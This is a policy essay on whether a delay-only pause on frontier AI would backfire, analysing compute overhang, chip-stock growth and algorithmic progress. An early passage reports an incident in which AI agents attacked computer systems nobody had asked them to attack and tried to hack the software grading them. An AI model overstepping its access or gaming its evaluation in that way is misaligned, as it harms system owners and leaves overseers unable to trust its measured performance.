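# Whether a Pause on Frontier AI That Ends Without an Alignment Solution Leaves the World Worse Off

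## What a delay-only pause is and what it is compared with

A pause on frontier AI is a temporary halt to the development of AI systems more capable than the best existing ones. "Frontier" refers to both the best existing systems and the few companies that build them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Advocates of a pause want time, above all for work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Nobody yet has an alignment solution, a method that does this reliably for advanced systems. A delay-only pause is one that ends without an alignment solution, with developers going back to building stronger systems. Critics have argued since 2023 that such a pause would leave the world worse off than no pause.

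A recent case illustrates what alignment researchers worry about. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, describes the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the software grading their performance. The damage was slight, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could have done catastrophic damage.

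Developers train and run such systems on compute, which consists of specialised chips, data centres and electricity. The economist Li Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. A company can use its compute to serve customers (called inference), to research ways to make models more capable, or to research ways to make them safer, and using more for one purpose leaves less for the others.

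The best-known objection to pausing also starts from compute. If chip production and research on training methods continue while large training runs are paused, developers accumulate chips and methods that they are not using. The overhang is the gap between the capability they have during the pause and the capability those chips and methods would let them build once it ends. If a company's compute doubled every six months, it would have four times as much after a one-year pause. It could then progress faster than usual for a while, and this catch-up would bring capability back towards the path it would have followed without the pause. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how far and how quickly capability would return to that path.

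### Pauses that teach nothing and pauses that teach something

A pause can fall short of an alignment solution and still produce useful knowledge. Gan models pauses with and without this gain in knowledge. In the scenario behind the model, a company at full speed gives half its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers. In one version of the pause, the company must use all its compute to serve customers, so safety research also stops and the company resumes knowing no more about alignment than before. In the other version, only capability research stops, and its compute goes to safety research, which then has 55 percent.

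In this model, safety research builds knowledge that scales down the danger of every later system. Gan fits the productivity of that research to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. At that rate, with all compute devoted to safety, the danger halves every 2.9 months, so six months would bring it down to about a quarter. Keeping the strongest system in the scenario under Gan's monthly limit on risk would require reducing the danger by a factor of 57, which would take more than 17 months. A six-month pause would therefore make real progress but leave a large danger. Since halving never reaches zero, what counts as a "solution" in a model of this kind depends on how much remaining risk one will accept. These figures only describe a scenario, because nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

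Enforcement favours the pause that teaches nothing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) includes a rule of this kind as a stopgap, partly because it is simple: companies would have to spend all their compute on outside customers. If safety research is to continue, somebody has to tell it apart from capability research, and the group expects regulators to find that very difficult because most projects mix the two. (Even under the strict rule, outside researchers could presumably study the existing models as customers, so "nothing" is a limiting case.)

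The effect of a pause also depends on when it happens. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone much or to act coherently in the world. He compares alignment work on those models to studying human psychology in bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, which Eli Lifland (2026) wrote for the AI Futures Project, answers that getting the risk very low would take many years. If Lifland is right, almost any pause that governments are likely to manage would be delay-only.

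### From the 2023 letter to the pacing proposals of 2026

The public dispute dates from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months while other AI development continued. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. The letter drew more than 31,000 signatures, but the laboratories did not stop.

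Over the following months, contributors to LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites for people concerned about AI risk, debated what would happen after a pause. Opponents of a pause expected alignment researchers to lose touch with the strongest models, hardware to accumulate and cause a sudden leap in capabilities, and development to move to countries with looser rules. Others thought the leap was possible but uncertain, depending on whether progress would return to its earlier trajectory or only resume at its earlier rate. Some feared instead that a pause meant to be short would never end.

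The demand had changed by September 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026) treats "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it, as one of three things that safe development needs, along with progress in safety and the ability to evaluate risk.

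By the summer, 1,386 employees of frontier companies had joined the argument with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. One signatory warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse." The AI Futures Project, which had already published an international proposal called Plan A, followed in August with its options for the United States alone. In September, Amodei called for slower progress. Lexie White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reported that other major developers backed the call, but that policymakers' reactions were mixed.

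"Pacing" is a broader term than "pausing", but Amodei uses it to exclude a halt. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as competition with China allowed. There is a separate dispute about companies stopping alone. Scott Alexander supports advocacy of a global pause but has criticised campaigners who focus on persuading people to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) defends them. Katja Grace, in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), argues that stopping too little is by far the greater danger and that a world which stopped would be unlikely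 to stay stopped for an extremely long time.

### Who stops, what stops and what ends it

People who debate a pause often have different kinds in mind, and an argument that works against one may not apply to another. A company or country that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up. A pause that binds everyone doesn't change who is ahead, but it requires far more agreement to start and maintain.

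What a pause stops matters at least as much. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks to improve alignment and better protect the model against theft. Other research continued, and in Lifland's modelling the median resulting delay to dangerous capabilities is only two or three days, a figure Lifland considers slightly too low. A halt to all capability research would cause a longer delay, and a halt to chip production would limit the hardware that accumulates during the pause.

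The effects of a pause depend on its length. Chip makers plan years ahead, so a pause of some months would probably leave their output almost unchanged, whereas a pause of many years could discourage investment and recruitment. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* (Robert M, LessWrong, drafted August 2023) points out that a longer pause also gains time if AI far beyond human ability would otherwise have arrived during it.

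Pauses also differ in how they end. Developers can prepare for a known expiry date, for instance by generating training data in advance. Repeal may come suddenly, and defection releases some developers before others. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop on its own terms, move its staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if nobody follows. A pause may also last until developers meet a condition. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, discuss an idea from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Developers would agree not to push perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, below a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. They could reach that milestone without an alignment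 solution, which would make the pause delay-only. The 2025 statement sets a condition much closer to a solution, so a prohibition on its terms would become delay-only mainly through repeal or defection.

| Proposal or decision | Who stops | What stops | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter of 2023 (Future of Life Institute) | All AI laboratories | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No fixed end; at least six months |
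| Stopgap pause (AI Futures Project) | US frontier companies | All improvement of frontier models, internal ones included | Finer rules that let training resume |
| Conditional pause (Irving) | One company | Frontier training runs, perhaps small-scale capability research too | Failure of others to follow |
| Perplexity limit (Larsen and colleagues) | Developers that commit to it | Training beyond the common limit | A milestone in understanding and monitoring AI |
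| Anthropic's delay (StanislavKrym) | One company | Pretraining of its next model | The planned start in January 2027 |

### The world without the pause

Whether a delay-only pause did harm depends on how it compares with the same world, from the same starting date, in which developers never stopped. Comparing it with a pause that ended in success doesn't settle this, because the delay-only pause will always look worse. Without a pause, researchers might know more about alignment because they had stronger models to study, or less because they had less time before dangerous systems arrived.

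One measure for the comparison is the probability of catastrophe, by which Gan means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan adds up the hazard over time, where the hazard is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet. A total hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so one percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, or a probability of about 11 percent. The AI Futures Project's worked example puts the risk at 75 percent, a total hazard of about 1.386, over the 18 months AI would take at full speed to go from fully automating coding to beating top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

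Adding up risk only to a fixed date, such as the end of 2030, favors a pause simply because a pause can push dangerous systems past that date. Gan instead adds up risk until developers reach a fixed level of capability, whenever that happens. This is the harder test for a pause, and it fits the critics' complaint better, since they expect developers to reach a given capability with less understanding of it after a pause.

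Overall welfare is a broader measure that includes the losses from delayed medicines, income and services, as well as any benefit to society from having longer to prepare. Gan reports risk and the value of AI services separately and does not convert one into the other. A pause could well lower the probability of catastrophe and still deprive people alive today of substantial benefits. Whether it left the world worse off would then depend on how one weighs the lower risk against those losses.

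### Doing harm and helping less than hoped

Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that the total hazard without a pause is 1.386, a probability of 75 percent, and that advocates expect a pause to lower it to 1.0, or 63 percent. Catch-up is then faster than they expected, and the total is 1.2, or 70 percent. The pause lowered the risk less than they expected, but the world is still safer than it would have been without one. The pause would have done harm only if the total had ended above 1.386.

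Arguments about overhang often blur this difference. Robert M finds four claims under the one label:

1. A pause does net harm, because of the overhang.
2. A pause helps less than a naive estimate suggests, because of the overhang.
3. People should not work for a pause, because the attempt will damage their public standing.
4. People should not work for a pause, because the same effort would achieve more elsewhere.

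Only the first claim, if true, would make a delay-only pause worse than no pause. The second could be true even if the pause was well worth having. The last two are about the campaign, though a pause that visibly failed might discredit later safety measures, which would be a harm of the pause itself. Gan mentions that overhang is only one of the ways a pause can backfire that the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists.

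Robert M breaks the claim of net harm into two conditions. Most alignment progress must come from studying models close to superhuman ability, and capability must rebound so fast after the pause that researchers have made less alignment progress by the time it reaches the same level. For example, capability might rise by one point in each of ten periods without a pause, whereas with a pause it might stay at zero for nine periods and jump ten points in the last. The jump would leave researchers almost no time with models of intermediate strength. But this example assumes that capability catches up completely, that danger begins at ten points rather than at two or seven, and that lessons from weaker models apply to dangerous ones.

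For the sake of argument, Robert M accepts the claim about where alignment progress comes from, but disputes the claim about speed. If the last stretch would take a couple of years without a pause, researchers would lose much time only if developers used up the overhang within months, or a year at most. Robert M doubts they would, because a pause would weaken demand for chips, research and staff at the same time. On this view, the default assumption should be that a side effect does not outweigh the main effect.

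That presumption puts the burden of proof on the critics, but it cannot prove them wrong. One commenter on the post accepts the reasoning for a thorough pause on AI research but not for a halt to only the largest training runs, which the commenter thinks is the only achievable kind. The commenter argues that about nine tenths of the overhang problem would remain if other research and chip production continued. Both views may be right, but about different pauses. Much of the disagreement is about how many more chips would be available when training resumed.

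## Hardware that builds up during a pause

Suppose governments forbid training runs above a certain size and leave the rest of the industry alone. Chip designers keep releasing better chips, factories keep producing them, and builders finish the data centres they had already begun. During the pause, the new chips run existing models for customers. When the limit lifts, a developer can switch some of them to training and manage a much larger run than it could have when the limit began. The world then has at most as many chips as it would have had without the pause, but nobody has trained the models of intermediate size.

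If compute doubles every six months, as in the usual example, a one-year pause leaves four times as much and a three-year pause leaves 64 times as much. These multiples depend heavily on the doubling time, and six months is probably too short for the world's stock of chips. Gan's figure describes the compute used in training runs. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI development, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown even faster, about fivefold a year since 2020. But training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while, because developers can use a larger share of their chips for training and let each run last longer. The stock of chips, which is what builds up during a pause, has grown more slowly.

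### How fast the stock grows

Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Sales* measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, so a newer chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations per second counts as 2.3. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly three times the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

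Growth has since been somewhat slower. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Once sales have grown steadily for long enough, the total stock grows at the same rate, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a similar figure of 2.6-fold a year for compute capacity. At 2.5-fold a year, there would be 2.5 times as much compute after a one-year pause and about 16 times as much after a three-year pause, a quarter of the usual 64. At Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, there would be 36 times as much after three years.

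A single company's compute can grow faster than the world's. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so a six-month doubling time was about right for OpenAI. That pace would be hard to sustain for three more years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together held 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If both quadrupled their compute every year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, their combined share would reach 60 to 80 percent after three years. That is conceivable, but other users would have to give up much of their share.

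Chip performance per dollar has also risen by about 49 percent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, a developer with a fixed budget could buy about 3.3 times as much compute after a three-year pause. Sales measured in computing power already include this gain, so multiplying the two would count it twice. Dividing the 2.5-fold annual growth in sales by 1.49 implies that spending grows about 1.7-fold a year, which agrees with the 70 percent annual growth in the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure.

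Performance per dollar improves in bursts. It rose by only 6 percent a year between early 2023 and mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The amount of hardware that built up during a one-year pause would depend partly on whether a new generation of chips arrived in that time. One probably will in 2027, since Nvidia has started shipping its Rubin chips, which Epoch AI's sales figures do not yet include. Those figures show signs that growth is slowing further, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only be a lull between generations.

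### Demand for chips when larger models are banned

All these figures assume that the pause does not affect chip sales, but Robert M and other defenders of a pause expect it to weaken demand. In the 2023 debate, both sides cited that year's chip shortage. Defenders took it as a sign that manufacturers expand cautiously even in a boom and would be more cautious during a pause. Critics answered that nobody can build factories much faster, and that demand from video games and existing AI models would keep the factories busy.

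A fall in demand could stop spending on chips from growing on the first day of the pause. If each dollar still bought 49 percent more compute every year, the stock of compute would be 2.1 times its initial size after one year and 6.3 times after three. This assumes that sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year, in which case a year's sales at the rate reached when the pause began would equal about 92 percent of the existing stock. After t years the stock would be 1 + 0.92 × (1.49^t − 1) / 0.40 times its initial size, where 0.92 and 0.40 are the natural logarithms of 2.5 and 1.49.

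| What happens during the pause | Stock after 6 months | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute doubles every six months | 2.0× | 4.0× | 64× |
| Compute grows 3.3-fold a year | 1.8× | 3.3× | 36× |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 1.6× | 2.5× | 16× |
| Spending stays flat, chips keep improving | 1.5× | 2.1× | 6.3× |
| Spending halves at once, chips keep improving | 1.3× | 1.6× | 3.7× |

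Manufacturers sold most of the existing stock in the last two years, so even constant sales would nearly double it in another year. Holding spending constant therefore makes little difference over one year, but over three years it removes more than half of the build-up. Even if spending halves, the stock still grows considerably over three years. The table includes no adjustment for ageing. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, so in the slow-growth rows a noticeable part of the stock would be too old for frontier training after three years.

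It is harder to say how far spending would fall. The fall might be modest, partly because frontier developers use less of the world's compute than their prominence suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the five with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Their share includes the chips that serve their customers, which would stay in use under a ban on larger models. The remaining compute goes to other companies' language models, to the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, and to models for images, biology and robotics. This argument is getting weaker, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole, and the more they hold, the more a rule aimed at them would affect chip makers.

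Demand for existing models is the critics' best evidence. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares demand for tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) with the number the world's chips could produce. Demand appears to be growing about tenfold a year and capacity about 3.4-fold, but the levels of both are very uncertain. At the end of 2025, the world's Blackwell chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on the length of the requests, while estimates of demand ranged from 200 million to 4 billion. Supply may still have exceeded demand then. Efficiency gains have also helped since. Epoch AI reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, almost twice as fast as raw compute.

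Both trends come from a period when models were improving. Part of the tenfold growth must have come from better models, especially ones that can write software with little help, and no stronger ones would appear during a pause. But adoption of the existing models was far from complete. Only about 47 percent of software developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day, and few can have used it as heavily as the Apple engineers who can reportedly spend $300 a day on tokens. Demand could therefore keep growing for some time without new models, though probably by much less than tenfold a year.

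### Shortages, power and money

A shortage softens the effect of lost demand, because manufacturers can sell the chips from cancelled orders to the next customer in line. By late 2025 the scarcest component was probably high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips. Three companies make most of it. A Micron executive quoted by Epoch AI called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry. Epoch AI calculates that four chip designers took more than 90 percent of the world's supply of this memory in 2025, and a similar share of the capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. The price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026.

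Consumer services also show signs of strain. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* discusses the limits AI companies place on monthly subscribers' usage. This is weaker evidence of a chip shortage, since a company that charges a flat fee for a costly service would need some limits even if chips were plentiful.

Shortages only partly support the critics. They suggest that sales would hold up during a pause, but they also stop the stock from growing faster than it already does, which makes a sudden surge less likely. Output can still rise quickly when a new design arrives. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled the computing power of its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026 with only about 65 percent more chips.

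Electricity affects when chips start running more than how many exist. Chips sit in warehouses until a site has enough power and cooling to run them. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Even if all chip sales had stopped then, the compute in operation would still have grown by 25 to 67 percent as owners installed the chips they had already bought. A pause gives time to expand the power supply for these chips. Some developers avoid waiting for the grid by using gas plants. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that plants like those supporting OpenAI's Stargate and Meta's Hyperion are fairly quick to build.

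A pause could hurt the build-up most by reducing its funding. AI companies and their suppliers are approaching $1 trillion a year in capital expenditure. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 projection that five of the largest buyers would soon be spending more than their operations brought in, which would make them depend more on lenders or cash reserves. Lenders who expected models to keep improving might well reconsider if a law banned better ones.

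Observers disagree about how much financing already limits the growth of AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from three companies that rent out compute, calls capital the primary bottleneck and cites an estimate of up to $50 billion for a gigawatt of capacity. Both describe an industry where developers are free to train larger models, so neither shows what lenders would do in a pause. Existing models do bring in a lot of money, however. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and a company earning that much has good reason to keep buying chips to serve its customers.

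How much hardware builds up would probably depend mainly on when people expect the pause to end. If companies know it will end in a year, they have every reason to keep ordering chips, but investors who cannot tell whether it will ever end may refuse to pay for new factories. A stock 2 to 2.5 times as large therefore looks like a reasonable estimate for a one-year pause. For a three-year pause, the plausible range is much wider, from about 4 to 16 times, and the critics' figure of 64 times is well above it.

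### From a stock of chips to a training cluster

No developer can train a model on all of the world's AI chips. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results over very fast connections, so developers put them on one site or a few closely linked ones. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If the world's stock has grown 2.6-fold since the end of 2025, to about 52 million, Colossus 2 has roughly 3 percent of it. In September 2026, Epoch AI's database of data centres covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, an average of about half a percent each.

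Ownership is more concentrated than location. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025. But these companies rent much of it out under contract, and the chips come in several makes that need different software. The stock is also split between countries, with 72 percent of the compute sold since 2022 going to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

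The first training run after a pause thus depends on how much the biggest sites have grown. Epoch AI reports that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Builders have already begun larger ones, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If a pause lasted through 2027 and construction stayed on schedule, the largest site at the end would be about 2.5 times as big as Colossus 2 is now. In that case, the largest site would grow about as fast as the whole stock.

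Starting from nothing takes much longer. Epoch AI has estimated how long a developer must wait at each scale of investment:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | About $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre, or a power plant for it | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
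| A major upgrade of a chip factory | About $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | About $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

On these estimates, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, though Epoch AI says the increase could be several months less. Construction records are broadly consistent with this. The dashboard figure for a gigawatt site is 2.1 years, and the sites Epoch AI has tracked range from 1 to 3.6 years. Once a building has its roof, Epoch AI assumes it takes another 150 days to fit it out and to install and connect the racks. A determined company can build faster, as xAI did when it finished the first Colossus site, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days.

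These delays limit a rebound only if companies wait until the pause ends to build. Under a rule that stops only large training runs, companies would keep building large sites to serve customers and could use them for training later. Developers can also rent compute from each other. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. A developer that already controls a suitable site could probably start a large run within weeks or months, whereas one that has to gather chips from many owners might need years.

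Critics need strong customer demand to explain why factories keep running during a pause, but the same demand would keep the chips busy when the pause ends. Developers would have to take chips away from paying customers to train models. If a company's stock of chips were 2.5 times as large and it gave training the same share as before, it could do a run 2.5 times as large. To match the fivefold growth that a normal year has brought, it would have to double that share, train for twice as long, or find methods that get more out of each chip.

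## Algorithmic progress during a pause

Training methods keep improving during a pause while chips accumulate, because a ban on large training runs leaves most research on methods legal. Researchers find ways to train an equally capable model with less compute, for instance by choosing better training text, changing the design of the network or writing code that keeps chips busier. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. A new method that needs a third of the compute to match an old one has a compute-equivalent gain of 3.

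Better methods multiply the effect of more chips. Suppose a developer comes out of a one-year pause with 2.5 times as much compute and methods three times as efficient. The model it could then train would have required 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 times the original compute with the old methods. After three years at these rates, the combined multiple is about 16 × 27, or more than 400. If efficiency grows only 1.6-fold a year, the combined multiple is 4 after one year and 64 after three. Over three years, the difference between these two rates of algorithmic progress changes the result nearly sevenfold, more than all the uncertainty about the chip stock does.

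### How fast methods improve

Algorithmic progress is usually said to cut the compute needed for a given level of performance threefold a year. This figure comes from Epoch AI, whose researchers found that the compute needed halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other estimates alongside it, with halving times of six and seven and a half months, one of them a guess by Amodei. The three estimates are close, but there is a lot of uncertainty. Epoch AI's *algorithmic progress in language models* reports that dozens of different statistical models gave a wide range of rates, and its estimate covers only pretraining.

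Other estimates are much higher or much lower. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and finds that the compute required fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. That includes gains from post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. But the estimate measures how fast compute requirements fall for a level that some model has already reached. Developers who are catching up can often learn from a stronger model, and during a pause nobody would have a stronger model to learn from.

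Controlled experiments on small models give the low estimates. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds progress of about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay fixed. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) paired public training recipes from each year from 2019 to 2025 with public text datasets from each of those years. In training runs of 10^19 operations, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Together, these gains come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

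### The compute behind 36 innovations

Whether researchers could keep up any of these rates depends on how much compute their experiments need. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. These were the leading open models at release, and both companies described their training in detail. Barnett also reviewed earlier models in each line, and included a method only if the developers had used it or cited it as an inspiration.

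For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the original paper, mainly by working out the compute used to train each model. Barnett also recorded the researchers' hardware capacity, the number of operations per second all their chips could perform. The experiments for the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Most of these are faster ways to do the same calculation, so researchers can test them without training a whole model, though the tests may need thousands of chips for a short time.

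Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. About half would have been possible if regulators had limited each project to the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about the same share under a limit of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would have to combine them with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

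The half that survives a strict cap is mostly the older half, however. Barnett's entries give the following counts:

| Cap on operations per innovation | Possible, of 28 dated up to 2023 | Possible, of 8 dated 2024 | Share of all 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 14 | 0 | 39% |
| 10^21 | 18 | 0 | 50% |
| 10^22 | 23 | 1 | 67% |
| 10^23 | 26 | 3 | 81% |
| 10^24 | 28 | 8 | 100% |

Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the number of operations per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in this group will take 10^24 operations in 2028, and Barnett accepts that a cap at that level might slow progress. The test of hardware caps is less informative about recent work because none of the 2024 entries has a hardware figure.

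Researchers may use far more compute than they need, though. A company with plenty of chips has little reason to use them sparingly, and five of the eight entries from 2024 came from DeepSeek, which was then training near-frontier models. Barnett expects that researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments, stop failing ones earlier and turn to methods that suit small models. However, his figures could also understate the compute needed, because published papers leave out most failed experiments and often the later tests that show whether a method still works at full size. The figures also exclude the unpublished methods of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

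These uncertainties matter less for a pause on frontier training than they would for a strict cap on research. The innovation in the catalogue that required the most compute took about 4 × 10^23 operations, at most 1/25 of what a frontier training run used in 2025. A rule that banned only runs larger than any before would not have prevented the original research on any of the 36 innovations.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

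Counting innovations gives the Transformer the same weight as a small change to the way a model splits up words. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead measured how much compute the main innovations saved. They trained small language models with and without each one and compared the compute needed to reach the same quality. Most innovations reduced it by less than a factor of two. Together, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9 relative to the LSTM, the older kind of network that the Transformer replaced. Including published estimates for improvements they did not test raises the total to about 76, compared with the 22,000 that Epoch AI's researchers had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

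Most of the missing gain appears to depend on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. They extrapolate that, at 2023 compute levels, moving from the LSTM to an early Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Together with a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, this accounts for 88 percent of the progress they can reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long, and a small error in the trend would change the result considerably. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, also found that methods designed for large runs made small models worse, while methods that help at every size gave a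 combined gain of up to 3.5-fold.

Eight chips were thus enough to invent the Transformer but not to show how useful it would be. Under a strict cap, researchers might overlook such a method among the many that look equally modest in small tests. They might also draw the wrong conclusions from small runs. A widely used rule from 2020 allocated too much of any extra compute to larger models and too little to more data, partly because it was based on small experiments. The research that corrected it in 2022 used about 10^23 operations, by Barnett's estimate.

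Some research is hardly possible without large training runs. Patel and Han argue that the main achievement of work on model design was to make more compute usable. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out and connections between chips can become too slow. Engineers can prepare for these problems during a pause, but they will probably discover some of them only when they try the larger run. The first run after the pause would then be slower and riskier than we would expect from multiplying the gains in chips by the gains in methods.

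Freezing the size of the largest run is a much milder restriction than a small cap on research. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought illustrates how a freeze might affect measured progress. He imagines a company that trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, the company's methods have become about 3.3 times as efficient. But part of that gain comes from the larger run. If the company tests its 2026 methods with only 10^25 operations, the 2025 methods might need 2.5 × 10^25 to match them, a gain of 2.5.

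These numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies to a pause. Companies probably compare new methods with their own from a few months earlier, when their runs were about the same size, so Davidson thinks the correction is small. Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute may slow algorithmic progress substantially, but their comparison spans more than a decade and a huge increase in scale. On this evidence, efficiency would probably improve somewhat less than threefold a year if companies could still train at today's largest scale, and perhaps 1.5- to 2-fold if a cap limited all research to small runs.

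### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

None of these studies covers the methods of 2026, which companies mostly keep secret. OpenAI released a partial record of its progress in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's successive models predict text, and acknowledges that publishing this would help competitors. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower value means better prediction.

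overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability of the right next token rose from 37 to 47 percent. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted the trend for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Across 13 models, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

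OpenAI plotted the loss against time, and better methods, more data and larger runs all lower it, so the plot does not show that methods are improving seven times as fast. Raschka would like to see the same models plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of larger runs from the rest.

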